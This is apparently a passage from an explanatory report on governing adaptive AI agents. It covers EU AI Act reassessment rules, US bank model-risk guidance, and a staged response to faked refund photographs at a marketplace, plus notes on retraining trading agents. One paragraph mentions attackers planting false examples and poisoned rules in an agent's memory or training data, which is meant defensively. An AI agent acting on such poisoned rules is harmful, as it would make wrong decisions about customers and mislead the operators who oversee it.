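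Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

The definition of substantial modification covers the whole system, so a new memory or tool could count as one even if the weights stay fixed. Providers of high-risk agents therefore have a reason to describe in advance what kinds of rules an agent may learn and what limits will apply.

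Most fraud agents probably fall outside these high-risk rules. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Its list of high-risk uses does not include refunds on goods or trading. Separate EU rules require investment firms to test trading algorithms before deploying or substantially updating them.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise US banks, published guidance on the risks of relying on models. They advised banks to validate models before use and after material changes, monitor them continually and review them at least once a year. The guidance predates language-model agents and does not address whether a new entry in an agent's memory is a material change. Supervisors can revise it, so a bank needs to check what currently applies to its agents.

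### Using adaptation and retraining together

For the marketplace, a combined response to generated photographs could work as follows:

1. *Keep limits in place.* Before any attack, the harness caps the refunds that a buyer can receive on the basis of photographs alone.
2. *Add a rule within hours.* After the first confirmed fake, staff require a video call or a returned item for similar claims. They first try the rule on past honest claims.
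3. *Review cases over the following weeks.* Staff confirm which claims were false and collect honest claims that look similar. They also check a random sample of all claims, including ones that the agent found unremarkable.
4. *Retrain and test.* Engineers train the model on a mix of old and new cases. They test it on later claims, on kinds of fake that they kept out of training, and on earlier attacks.
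5. *Replace the old version gradually.* The new model first makes decisions that staff can compare with the old model's but that don't affect customers. It then takes over a small share of claims, and engineers keep the old version ready.
6. *Remove rules that are no longer needed.* Staff test the new model without each temporary rule before deleting it. The limits stay.

The random sample in the third step matters because the agent's own decisions affect which frauds staff find. If staff reviewed only the claims the agent flagged, the new model would learn little about the fakes the old one missed. Reviewing the cases also makes it harder for an attacker to plant false examples. Staff can delete a poisoned rule, but removing the effect of a poisoned training example usually requires retraining.

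A trading agent's operator has less reason to retrain the main model quickly. There may be only one or two crashes to learn from, and training on recent calm months could weaken what the model learned from those crashes. The operator can immediately reduce trade sizes and refit a small volatility model every day. A few months of poor returns are weak evidence that the main model needs retraining. A failed skill test is better evidence. For example, GPT-4o scored low on calculating how an option's value responds to changes in price, though giving the agent a calculator might solve that problem more cheaply than retraining.
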